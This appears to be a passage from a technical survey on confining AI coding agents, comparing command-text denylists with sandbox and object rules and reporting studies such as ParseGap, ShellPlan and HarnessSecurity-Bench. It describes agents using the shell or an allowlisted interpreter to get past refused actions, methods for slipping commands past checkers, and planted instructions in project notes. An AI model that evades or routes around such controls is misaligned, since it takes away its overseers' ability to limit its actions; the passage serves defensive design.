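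Text filters also fail by refusing harmless commands. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a developer's record of 118 agent failures, describes a filter that blocked a documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports on a research team that used command rules to keep an agent away from part of the team's code. In 54 cases, the harness refused a whole line of chained commands because just one of them contained a guarded word. The team warns that its counts can't be used to calculate a rate. Still, each pattern added to a denylist can block more legitimate work, and users who meet too many refusals may switch the filter off.

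### What public reports add

Zhong and colleagues started from 290 incident reports, dated 2024 to 2026, about 13 harnesses. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the agent had correctly carried out a destructive action the user had asked for.

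The researchers described each of the 290 reports and sorted them into 158 incidents with confirmed damage, 49 exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They then attributed the causes to the model, the harness and the user. One report can have several causes, so the counts by cause overlap and do not add up to 290.

In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around a policy that covered only the built-in tools. Sometimes it had little choice, because several harnesses lack built-in tools for renaming, moving or copying files. In other cases, it used the shell for a read, write or deletion that the harness had just refused. The policies named the right files but didn't cover access through the shell, so these cases are not evidence that matching text works badly.

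In 52 of the reports, a filter did examine the shell command, but the wording it checked did not reveal what the command would do. (An earlier version of the paper has 55 in a similar category.) These reports are closer to the problem that Chen and Lin studied. Agents got past such filters by joining commands, switching to another programming language, or giving harmful arguments to a program that the user had approved. Several of these methods fall outside the denylist study, which tested only single commands and assumed that the filter matched them correctly.

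The 52 reports make up 18% of the collection, but this is not a failure rate. The collection includes weaknesses that had harmed nobody, and there is no count of the sessions in which a filter worked or was never needed. People are also more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a filter that stopped a bad command. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but these totals don't show how safe each product is, because a product collects more reports if more people use it or if it has a busy public issue tracker.

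Larger collections are still limited to problems that someone chose to report. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched more systematically, starting with a defined pool of 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety issues.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving all kinds of agents. Coding agents are the largest group, with 67 incidents. Researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 as attacks on released products, and 72 caused harm in the wild. Sixty-two of those 72 had no attacker, and only 2 involved prompt injection. The most common cause was the agent acting on the wrong target.

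So far, attackers who study a denylist and pick a command it lacks appear mostly in demonstrations, while most reported damage comes from mistakes. That is somewhat reassuring about text filters, which should do best against mistakes in common commands. But public reports are likely to miss many of the mistakes that filters stop. They are also likely to miss some of the attacks that get through, since a stolen password may leave no visible trace.

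## Why does a rule on the object survive rephrasing?

A text denylist fails if it lacks even one wording of a command. A rule on an object survives rephrasing because it applies when a process tries to reach the object, however the command is worded. The idea predates coding agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, even though some of them could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a running program makes to data, devices or other programs against what the program's user may access. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyse and test.

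Applied to an agent, the argument for object rules has four premises:

1. Every route to the harm must touch the object.
2. Every touch passes a point that the monitor controls.
3. The monitor recognises the object at that point.
4. The agent cannot change the rule or the monitor.

If all four hold, a rule that refuses the access prevents the harm however the agent words its command. As before, let D(o, s) be the set of wordings that produce the harmful effect o in state s. Write acc(w, s) for the accesses that the text w would make in state s if nothing stopped it. Each access is a pair of an object and a kind of use, such as (login key, read). The first premise then becomes

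for every w in D(o, s): (x, k) ∈ acc(w, s)

where x is the object and k the kind of use. The other three premises ensure that the monitor refuses (x, k) whenever it occurs, so no w in D(o, s) succeeds. Nobody has to work out which wordings the set contains, and it can even be infinite.

### Rules without commands

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave such rules a general form, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, which is a context with its own set of powers, such as one user's programs. Each column stands for an object, and each entry lists what that domain may do with that object. When a program tries to read a file, the part of the system that handles files looks up the entry and refuses if it doesn't contain "read". A small matrix for a developer's computer might look like this:

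| | Project files | Login key | Package server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own programs | owner, read, write | owner, read, write | connect |
| Agent's processes | read, write | nothing | connect |

A text rule checks a command and its arguments, while a lookup in the matrix checks a domain, an object and a right. Two commands that request the same access from the same domain therefore get the same answer from the matrix. The state of the machine also causes less trouble than it does for a text rule, because by the time a process asks for a file, the shell has filled in its variables and the program has read its settings.

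The agent needs its own row. Normally, a program that an agent starts runs with the user's privileges, so the operating system applies the user's row to it. A sandbox in effect gives the agent's processes a separate row, which their child processes must share. The monitor also needs a reliable way to tell which row applies. In an idealised system that Lampson describes, processes communicate only by messages, and the system itself adds the sender's number to each message, so no process can pose as another.

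### Where the premises can fail

Some harms don't touch the protected object. Lampson lists three ways one user can harm another: destroying or changing data, reading or copying it without permission, and degrading the service, for instance by using up all the disk space. An agent can fill a disk with its own files, and no rule on the user's files will stop it. Secrets are a more common problem, because the password in a guarded file may also be in a backup or a log, where the rule on the file doesn't protect it.

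Sometimes the route does touch the object, but the agent's task requires the same access. An agent allowed to write to a source file can also ruin it, and blocking that access would prevent the work as well as the harm.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access pass through the monitor. They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. According to Anderson, computers of the time fell short because their hardware checked memory references by users' programs but usually suspended the checks for the operating system. The operating system's service functions often could not identify their caller, so a malicious user could try to get the operating system to make a reference that the user's own program was not allowed to make.

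Coding agents have similar gaps. A policy on their built-in tools covers only one route to a file, and agents have used the shell to get around such policies. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this by sitting on the host, outside the agent's isolated environment, where all input and output has to pass, whereas a monitor on tool calls receives only the actions that the agent declares. *ParseGap* found that a text rule could switch off an object rule in Codex CLI. When every part of a command matched an allow rule, the harness ran the command without the read-only sandbox that the user had chosen.

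Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which mediates the system calls of coding agents, does reuse results. It refers requests that its prepared profile doesn't cover to a language model and reuses each answer for the rest of the run. The model can also extend a permission to everything below a parent folder, so later requests for other files there aren't judged separately. This must save many calls to the model. But the model judges each new request in the context of the task and the tool call, so the agent's wording might influence the decision, whereas it can't influence a matrix lookup.

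A rule can fail to recognise an object because the rule contains a name, while the harm depends on the object the name refers to. In Lampson's design, the protection system gives every object a number that is valid everywhere. Rules for agents mostly use file paths and host names, but one file can have two paths, and a host name can be changed to point to a new address. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' tool calls, has formal proofs for its core checker. Its monitor can still follow its lookup rule correctly and approve the wrong recipient if a compromised directory supplies a wrong address. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

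The agent must also be unable to change the rule, directly or indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder ask how one would find out whether a person named O'Hara could ever access file X. One must check the file's current permissions, whether O'Hara can change them, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. In Lampson's matrix, a domain with the "owner" right to an object can add any other right to that object. An agent that runs under the user's account owns the user's files, so it can usually reverse an ordinary permission setting on them. It can also change a rule stored in a project folder where it may write.

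Finally, somebody has to verify that the monitor works. Anderson judged it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of 1972, which had 100,000 instructions or more. Modern ones have millions of lines of code, so confidence in their access checks comes mainly from long use and bug fixes, and falls well short of the proof Anderson wanted.

### How much each rule must cover

Suppose that 220 programs on a computer can print the contents of a file, which is close to the number that Chen and Lin found missing from typical denylists. A list that blocks 99% of them leaves two. An agent that tries the programs in random order, without repeats, reaches one of the two after

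(220 + 1) / (2 + 1) ≈ 74

attempts on average, and after 219 at most. An attacker who has read the list needs only one attempt.

A cap on refusals makes random search much less likely to succeed. The search succeeds less than 3% of the time if the harness stops the agent after three refusals, and about 17% of the time with twenty attempts. Unlike a random search, real agents will often try common programs first, which the list is likely to contain. But an agent that works out why it was refused may then pick an unusual one. A list with 99% of the programs could therefore stop nearly every accident but hardly any deliberate attacks.

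Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the work factor, which is the effort needed to get round a protection relative to an attacker's resources. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords may be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them in less than half a second. The denylist in the example has a work factor of at most 219 attempts. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that many protection mechanisms have no such number because systematic trying cannot defeat them. The attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the implementation. An object rule is one of these mechanisms as long as the four premises hold.

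The figure of 220 also understates what a text denylist must cover, since each newly installed program may add to it. Once a programming language is available, the possible wordings are unlimited, because a programmer can always write another script with the same effect, if only by adding steps that do nothing. Blocking the whole language would solve this but would also prevent much ordinary work. Patching the list after each incident has a weakness that Anderson saw in "tiger teams", the groups that tested computers by trying to break into them. Repairing every flaw a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all.

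An object rule covers system calls instead. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do something the program cannot do itself, such as open a file. All 220 programs must make one to open the file, and so must any script. The kernel's developers decide which calls exist, and installing an ordinary program adds none.

A rule on the object still requires some enumeration. Opening, renaming and deleting a file use different calls, and some of these have several variants. Schneider illustrates the general problem in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) with a rule against sending messages. Whoever writes the rule must identify every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". But for files, the list is short and the same for every program, so a few specialists can maintain it for everyone.

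A denylist that misses two of the 220 programs still blocks the other 218, whereas an object rule with a misspelled path blocks none of them. But a developer can find the misspelling by trying to read the file once from inside the sandbox, while finding the two missing programs would take a search like Chen and Lin's.

### Predicting an access and observing one

Rice's theorem rules out a perfect filter that analyses what each script will do instead of checking it against a list of commands.

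No checker can always determine whether a script will ever open a certain secret file. Suppose one could. For any program p that only calculates and never touches the file, we could write a script that runs p and then opens the file. The script opens the file if and only if p finishes, so the checker would also determine whether any calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve in general.

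Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many for a filter to check. The theorem also doesn't rule out filters that refuse when in doubt, and many ordinary scripts are simple enough to pass such a filter.

A monitor at the system call has an easier task. When a process tries to open a file, the monitor checks whether that file is on the list, however complicated the program is. It doesn't have to predict whether the script will ever open the secret file. If p never finishes, the script never makes the request and the file stays closed.

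*Tether* (2026) also works out a command's meaning by observing it run. It runs the command in a copy-on-write layer, which keeps changes apart from the real files, and sends network requests through a proxy that can intercept them. It uses the system calls to infer actions such as reading, copying and uploading, and applies its policy to those actions. The layer provides a disposable copy of the agent's environment, which a text filter lacks.

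### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out which policies are within reach of a mechanism that watches a program's steps and stops the program before it breaks a rule. Let σ be one execution, meaning the sequence of steps in one run, and let P̂(σ) be true if that execution is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

- The policy judges each execution by itself. A set of executions complies if and only if P̂(σ) is true for every σ in the set.
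- A bad beginning cannot become good later. If P̂(τ) is false for a finite beginning τ, then P̂(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- A bad execution goes wrong after finitely many steps. If P̂(σ) is false, then P̂ is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because the bad thing, a forbidden access, happens at an identifiable step. Basin (2012), summarizing Schneider's result, notes that history-based access control, in which earlier actions affect later permissions, is also a safety property.

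A monitor cannot enforce a ban on information flow, because whether a secret influenced a message depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one execution. It can enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second state the monitor refuses every attempt to send a message. This keeps the file's contents from leaving in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

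The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Schneider gives the example of a rule limiting how many seconds anyone must wait for a resource. It is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by stopping a program, because time keeps passing. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) corrects the original classification, which included some policies that no execution monitor can enforce. A ban on opening one file raises neither problem, because the check is simple and the kernel can refuse the request.

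In Schneider's basic model, the monitor ends a program that is about to break a rule. An operating system more often returns an error and lets the program continue. Schneider shows that allowing monitors to respond in either way does not change which policies they can enforce. An agent that receives an error can try again, but as long as the premises hold, the monitor will refuse the next attempt too.

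### Three separate choices

Comparisons of text rules and object rules often mix up three choices. A rule can name a verb (an action or a program) or an object. It can be part of a denylist or an allowlist. And it can apply to the text of a command or to an attempted access. Existing rules combine these in various ways:

| Rule | What it names | Type of list | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
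| Deny patterns for `.env` files | Programs and a file name | Deny | Text |
| Permission for all `python` commands | A program | Allow | Text |
| Windows application control | Programs | Allow | Access, when a program starts |
| Sandbox that blocks one file | An object | Deny | Access |
| Sandbox that opens only the project folder | An object | Allow | Access |

A rule on an object survives rewording mostly because it checks the access instead of the command's text. Even a rule that names no object can survive rewording this way. For example, a sandbox that refused every write would make programming impossible, but it would block writes from any program. The shell can start any number of programs that write, but they all have to use one of the few ways to write that the kernel offers.

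Naming the object solves that problem, because the agent can still write everywhere else. Naming it in a text rule achieves much less, as the `.env` patterns show. The rule also has to name the right object. Under Windows application control, an attacker can often do the harm with an approved program, such as a debugger. The attack then never touches a forbidden program, so the first premise is false.

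An allowlist blocks anything its author didn't think of, whereas a denylist lets it through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access on permission, a principle they call fail-safe defaults. People soon notice a mistake in an allowlist because it tends to block something legitimate, but a mistake in a denylist tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. This applies to objects as well as commands. A rule against reading one credential file works however the command is worded, but it doesn't protect a second credential file that its author forgot. A sandbox that opens only the project folder protects both files, provided they are outside the folder.

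### Would a strict command allowlist do as well?

A developer could keep the text rules and apply fail-safe defaults to them by permitting very few commands. A strict command allowlist refuses any wording that is not on it, so inventing new wordings doesn't help an agent. It also refuses a command before any part of it has run, which a check at the system call cannot do.

Each entry in a list of permitted commands assumes that everything the command can do is acceptable, whatever state the machine is in. That is easy to accept for a command that prints the date, but much harder for one that runs a project's tests, because the agent can edit the tests. Even programs for inspecting files can be unsafe to permit by name. All eight checkers in *ParseGap* let through some of these programs with arguments that made them write files or start other programs.

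A stricter gate can also check a command's arguments. ShellPlan, the gate proposed in *ParseGap*, accepts only part of Bash's syntax and limits which programs and files a command may touch. Agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without a gate. Its threat model excludes reads of files outside the project, where a developer's login keys normally are. Insofar as ShellPlan limits files, it is not a pure command allowlist, because it works out from the command's text which objects the command will reach.

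A strict command allowlist may be enough for an agent with a narrow job, such as producing the same two reports every night from files it cannot change. But a coding agent has to build and test software, so its allowlist will almost certainly include a programming language or a build tool. Either can run code the agent has just written, and because the allowlist doesn't limit what that code does, only restricting what the process can reach will limit it.

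## What happens when both kinds of rule face the same commands?

Researchers usually test text rules and object rules separately. In *ParseGap*, Jieyu Li of Fudan University gave the same commands to the checkers of eight coding agents and to one product's sandbox, and recorded what the commands did when they ran. Li also built a command gate, ShellPlan, which is a strong argument for checking commands rather than objects.

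Vendors already know that their approval checks can fail. Li counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass an agent's approval checks for shell commands. Ten mainstream agents account for 58, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for the other 113. The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look for flaws, so OpenClaw isn't necessarily the least safe of the eleven.

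### How the test worked

The eight products were Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline, Continue and Roo Code. With w for the text of a command, a checker's verdict is

v(w) = rules(parse(w))

where "parse" splits the text into commands and "rules" compares them with the user's lists. If v(w) is "allow", the shell runs w under a confinement κ(w), which may be a sandbox or nothing at all.

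Li gave each command to the vendor's unmodified checker and separately ran it in Bash, inside an isolated container with no network. Monitors recorded which programs started and which files changed. A checker fails on a command if it allows the command and running it, given the state of the machine, has an effect the policy prohibits.

The main policy was read-only. It permitted 18 programs for inspecting files, some read-only Git commands, and restricted forms of two other programs. It prohibited every other program and every lasting change to a file. Li expressed this policy as closely as each vendor's rule language allowed, except for Cline, which has no allowlist.

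Six collections of attacks supplied 4,174 commands that broke the policy when Bash ran them. They include 33 published exploits, 968 commands made from attack templates and 2,685 automatically generated variants. Li left out commands that did nothing prohibited, so a checker gets no credit for stopping an attack that wouldn't have worked.

### Where approval and execution part

*ParseGap* traces the failures to 17 root causes. Two are permissive default settings and the other 15 are defects. Most of the causes occur at one of three points.

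The checker and the shell can split the same input into different commands. In two of the products, a flaw in a shared parser library hides a second command inside the arguments of a harmless first one, so even well-written deny rules can't match it. Seven of the root causes are parsing faults of this general kind.

The two can also read every word of a command the same way and still differ on what an approved program does with its arguments. Programs for inspecting files have this weakness, as already mentioned. Li collected 55 such cases from the manuals of allowlisted programs. One product has hand-written guards for 15 individual programs, but its checker still allowed 20 of the 55 cases.

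A checker's verdict may also determine whether a command runs in a sandbox, so a wrong "allow" can remove the protection that would have contained the mistake.

The table shows the results under the read-only policy. The last column counts harmless commands that the checker didn't approve by itself.

| Checker | Attack templates allowed (of 968) | Approved-program cases allowed (of 55) | Harmless commands referred (of 161) |
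|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 41 | 4 |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 47 | 3 |
| Cline | 42.7% | 44 | 0 |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 41 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 41 | 6 |
| Continue | 2.5% | 9 | 18 |
| Codex CLI | 2.1% | 39 | 37 |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 20 | 28 |

Codex CLI and Gemini CLI stopped nearly all the attack templates but allowed most of the approved-program cases. In these cases, the checker parses the command correctly but has no information about the program, so better parsing can't fix them.

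### The same 55 cases in a sandbox

Li also ran the 55 commands in Codex's read-only sandbox, with no allow rules. None of them made a lasting change to a file. The sandbox did just as well on the 33 published exploits and on 28 commands that try to change project files.

Comparing the checkers' 9 to 47 failures with the sandbox's zero is not quite fair, because they were scored differently. A checker failed if the command changed a file or started a prohibited program, while the sandbox failed only if a file had changed. Eighteen of the 55 cases were about starting programs. Of the other 37, Codex's checker still allowed 31 and Mistral Vibe's allowed 13, so the difference in scoring explains only part of the gap.

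The policy was also easy for the sandbox to enforce. It prohibited all lasting changes, and a read-only sandbox blocks all of them without distinguishing between files. Li did not run the largest attack collections in the sandbox, so its perfect result covers 116 commands rather than 4,174.

Codex has a second sandbox mode that lets commands write to the project folder. In that mode, none of the 968 attack templates changed a file outside the project, and the sandbox protected all eight targets in the folder where Git keeps its own data. It allowed all 20 commands that changed ordinary project files, as intended. Some of those commands deleted files, and the sandbox has no way to detect whether the user wanted a deletion.

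The test didn't cover reading files outside the project, so the result isn't evidence about password theft. A sandbox that blocks every write may still let an agent read a login key. Protecting the `.env` files in the earlier example would require a rule on reading, which this test didn't include.

### How an allow rule switched the sandbox off

When Li combined the same read-only sandbox with allow rules for the inspection programs, 39 of the 55 cases got through. This is the same number that Codex's checker allowed without the sandbox, because a full match with the allow rules switches the sandbox off.

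Let A be the set of harmful commands that the checker allows, and B the set that can do their harm inside the sandbox. If every approved command still ran in the sandbox, a harmful command would have to get past both, and the successful ones would be

A ∩ B

In Codex, commands in A skip the sandbox, while commands outside A may still run inside it. The set that can succeed is then

A ∪ B

Of the 55 cases, 39 are in A and none are in B, counting lasting file changes for the sandbox. The intersection is therefore empty. The union has 39 members, so adding a list of safe programs made the combination as weak as the list.

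Li classes this as a defect and reported it to OpenAI in November 2026. But OpenAI documents the switch-off. Its page on rules defines "allow" as running the command outside the sandbox without asking. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that its engineers use such rules so that common harmless commands don't interrupt their work. One example permits a tool that reads code changes on GitHub. The tool needs a network connection, which a sandbox may block. Elsewhere, OpenAI recommends rules when a workflow needs "a specific exception".

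The design makes sense for exceptions. But "allow" sounds like permission to run, so a developer who has chosen read-only mode may add harmless-looking programs to the list just to reduce prompts. This removes the sandbox from programs whose arguments the rules don't fully check.

Li also tried attacks of all these kinds on the complete products, with two language models proposing the commands. Of the 66 attempts made under rules meant to prevent the effect, 56 succeeded, including all ten against Codex in read-only mode. In six of the ten failed attempts, the model declined to run the command. In two, the model reworded the command, and the new version triggered a request for approval. Only in the other two was the command stopped as given by a product's check. Li told the models to run the test commands, so the trials show that an agent can reach the flaws, but not how often one would in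 ordinary work.

### Built-in controls switched on and off

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the controls in ordinary-looking programming tasks. They planted misleading instructions in the agents' environment, such as project notes that presented a harmful step as part of the job. Six products, all using the same language model, attempted the tasks with each control on and off. For products that allowed both settings, the table shows the share of attack checks that succeeded and the share of task checks that passed.

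| Control | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task checks passed, off | Task checks passed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Path limits | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

The rows can't rank the controls, because each control had its own tasks and attacks. Denylists look best, which is surprising after Chen and Lin's findings, but there were only two denylist tasks, and in one of them the attack never succeeded even without a list. In the other, the planted text steered the agent towards copying a signing key, and the lists presumably covered the command it would use. Attacks on gptme, which has a fixed denylist that Zhu and colleagues couldn't switch off, succeeded 40% of the time, the same as in three other products with their lists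 off. A denylist can work very well against an attack its author foresaw, but this test included no attacker who had studied the list.

The path limits allow a better comparison because different products faced the same tasks. All three limits restrict where the agent may write. Attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex, but only from 92.5% to 90% in Qwen Code, and it stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. The results probably differ because the products apply the limits in different places. Codex applies its limit through the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's path rules don't cover programs that open files on their own, such as the helper programs in these attacks.

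Allowlists failed in a familiar way, by permitting a program that could run what they blocked. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a planted script, and the agent then ran it through a programming language on the allowlist. The agent had already finished the checks that the task legitimately required.

Read-only mode stopped nearly all the attacks, but few had succeeded without it. It also halved the share of task checks that passed. Of the 367 checks lost, 347 required lasting changes to files. Less drastic restrictions also interfere with agents' work. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company-style controls, such as limited network access and read-only file systems. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by up to 167.3%. Blocked agents often kept going until they ran out of time or produced a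 wrong solution.

### A gate that runs only what it has checked

Li's ShellPlan tries to fix the command gate instead of moving the decision to the object. The products' checkers read a command, and then a shell reads it again. ShellPlan does both jobs itself:

1. It compiles the text once into a plan, which lists the programs to run, their arguments and any files the command line tells the shell to open. If the text uses a part of Bash that ShellPlan doesn't support, it refers the command to a person.
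2. It checks every program in the plan, including those in nested commands. For 20 common utilities, a specification lists the permitted options and arguments, and ShellPlan refers anything else.
3. It fills in variables and wildcards itself and checks the resulting arguments again.
4. It asks the operating system to start each approved program with those arguments. No shell receives the text.

Steps 1 and 4 remove the disagreement between the two readings but don't address what a program does with its arguments. An early version without the utility specifications still let through 32 of the 55 approved-program cases. The finished version let through none of them, and none of the 4,174 attack commands overall.

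Li wrote both the gate and most of the tests, so the zero result could partly reflect a gate fitted to those tests. Two rounds of audits found 33 root causes of error in earlier versions, 14 of them security problems, before Li froze the code for the final measurements. Li also replayed 60 recorded agent sessions as independent material, and the results give some reassurance. ShellPlan approved 348 commands under the read-only policy, and the only prohibited changes were five updates to a file that Git uses for bookkeeping, which Li had listed as an exception.

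Li also proves that every program ShellPlan starts either belongs to the approved plan or is one of the gate's own fixed checks. A second proof limits which files the plan can write and which further programs it can start. It assumes that the programs and settings outside the project are trustworthy and that each specified utility behaves as its specification describes. Li tested part of the second assumption on 1,213 program options. ShellPlan correctly identified whether the next word belonged to the option in every case, though an early round of the test had found nine mistakes.

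The second proof doesn't cover programs without a specification, such as test runners. When Li permitted a common Python test runner in the replayed sessions, 44 of 398 approved commands had effects outside the policy, all from running tests.

ShellPlan referred 12 of the 161 harmless commands to a person, fewer than the three strictest product checkers did. But it doesn't support changing the current folder, and one agent began every recorded command by doing so, so ShellPlan admitted none of that agent's 108 read-only steps. Li suggests the gate could track the current folder.

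In the live benchmark already mentioned, the gate reduced task completion most for weaker models. Six leading models completed 56 of 60 tasks with ShellPlan, including all 36 ordinary programming tasks. Four smaller models completed 18 of 40, compared with 33 without a gate. Eleven of the 15 tasks they lost were deliberately written to call for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. The stronger models usually found another way to write the command. Nobody was available to approve referred commands, so the losses would probably be smaller in normal use.

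### How far is ShellPlan still a text rule?

Like a text rule, ShellPlan starts from the written command and must check it before a program runs. However, it checks the words after expansion and passes those same words to the program, so the program cannot receive arguments that differ from the ones checked.

ShellPlan still leaves a gap between arguments and effects, because it doesn't check which files an approved program opens once it is running. It relies on a specification of the program, so somebody must study each new program and write one. The sandbox doesn't require this knowledge of each program.

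ShellPlan comes close to an object rule for files that the command line directs the shell to open. When the policy permits writing to the project, ShellPlan checks the path again as the file is opened, one folder at a time, and refuses if the path now leads elsewhere. It is therefore a text-based allowlist with an object check on one way of opening a file. Running ShellPlan inside a sandbox would cover the programs it has no information about, and it never switches a sandbox off.

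A gate can also refuse some actions that a simple object rule must permit. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that translates a command into an action, finds out where its targets really are, and judges the action by the zone they are in. On Linux, Jing ran 57 test scripts that should have been refused and 8 harmless ones. Without protection, 25 scripts had a prohibited effect. The gate reduced this number to 0, while AppArmor, a part of Linux that limits which files a program may use, reduced it to 8, although Jing had written its profile to express the same policy. All 8 harmless scripts ran under both.

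One reason is that a rule granting write access to a folder also lets a program destroy its contents. The gate can distinguish editing a file from deleting the whole folder because it checks both the action and the object. This is an advantage for gates, but the test was small, and Jing wrote both the rules and the cases. The gate also can't track a variable from one statement to the next, and it covers only files, so it would miss harm done over the network.

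### A language model as the judge

*ParseGap* includes a third kind of check, in which a language model reads each command and decides whether to allow it. The live benchmark had 90 attack runs and 100 harmless tasks for each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Typical checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
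| Model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

The judge was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on a remote server. It did far better on attacks than Roo Code's text rules. It also prevented fewer tasks from being completed than ShellPlan did, because a model can recognise a harmless command that nobody has listed. Its checks took six seconds per task, which would be a minor delay in a long session.

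Six successes in 90 is a low rate for accidents but a high one for an attacker who can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (84/90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent, and a stronger judge would probably miss fewer attacks.

Jing found large differences between model judges. Three models judged 99 commands that the policy prohibited, and would have run 4%, 24% and 53% of them immediately. Jing reached the models through an outside service that didn't verify which model had answered. None of the models refused any of 40 permitted commands, but they referred between 18% and 65% of those to a person. Some verdicts also changed when Jing rewrote the same case for another operating system, so a model's verdict depends partly on wording, even though it can take a command's purpose into account.

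## How are files and hosts guarded below the shell?

Command gates and model judges check a command before it runs, while a sandbox controls access to files and network connections when a running process requests them from the kernel.

### What happens when a program opens a file

Suppose an agent runs a Python script that tries to read the user's login key. On Linux, the script's request to the kernel goes through these steps:

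1. The process makes the system call for opening a file. It passes a path and states whether it wants to read, write or both. The kernel takes over, and the process waits.
2. The kernel follows the path one folder at a time, including any links, until it reaches the file's inode. The inode is the kernel's record of the file. It holds the owner, the permissions and the location of the data, but not the name.
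3. The kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions and then consults any active security modules, such as AppArmor. One refusal is enough.
4. If every check passes, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Otherwise it returns an error, and the script has nothing to read from.

Any other program would go through the same steps to open the file, whatever the wording of its command.

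After a process opens a file, later reads use the file descriptor, so the kernel doesn't follow the path again. Landlock, a Linux security module for sandboxing, checks access rights when the process opens the file and attaches them to the descriptor. Those rights stay the same even if the process passes the descriptor to another process outside the sandbox (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*).

A file descriptor opened before the sandbox started keeps the wider rights it had then. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes an early sandbox, Janus, that dealt with this by making a new process close all its open descriptors before starting the restricted program.

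### Why child processes can't escape the limits

A harness can inspect a tool call, but it cannot control the programs that the call starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to enforce limits in the operating system. A new process inherits the restrictions of the process that created it and passes them on to any process it starts.

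Under Landlock, a process can add restrictions to itself but never remove any. Let P be the set of accesses a process has now, and R the set that a new group of rules would permit. After the process applies the new rules, it has

P′ = P ∩ R

Each group of rules forms a layer, and the kernel grants an access only if every layer permits it. A script can't gain access to more files by starting other programs.

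OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists Git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits. The script in the malicious build dependency described earlier would inherit them too, because it runs as a descendant of the build command. If the sandbox blocks the build command from reading the login key, it also blocks the script.

However, a process can also send a request to a program that is already running. That program isn't a descendant of the process, so it has its own, possibly wider, rights. Garfinkel's example is a background service that looks up user accounts for other programs. Docker, which runs software in containers, is a more serious case on a developer's machine. Anthropic warns that access to the socket programs use to communicate with Docker's background service effectively gives access to the whole host. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events,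 which applications use to control each other, because a command could use them to launch applications outside the sandbox.

### Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

According to the Linux kernel documentation, a Landlock rule describes an action on an object, which is either a file hierarchy (a folder and everything below it) or a TCP port (a numbered endpoint for network connections). Any user can apply such rules to their own processes without an administrator's help. The rules form an allowlist, so for each kind of access they cover, the kernel permits only what a rule grants.

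Salaün contrasts Landlock with seccomp, another part of Linux, which filters system calls. Seccomp can stop a process from opening any network connections, but it can't enforce a rule about a particular file because it receives only the memory address where the file's path is stored.

Bubblewrap is a small program that uses mount namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the folder tree. According to OpenAI, Codex builds that view by first making the whole file system read-only, then adding the writable folders on top, and finally making certain subfolders of those read-only again. When rules overlap, the narrower path takes precedence, so a writable project can contain a blocked folder, which can itself contain a writable one.

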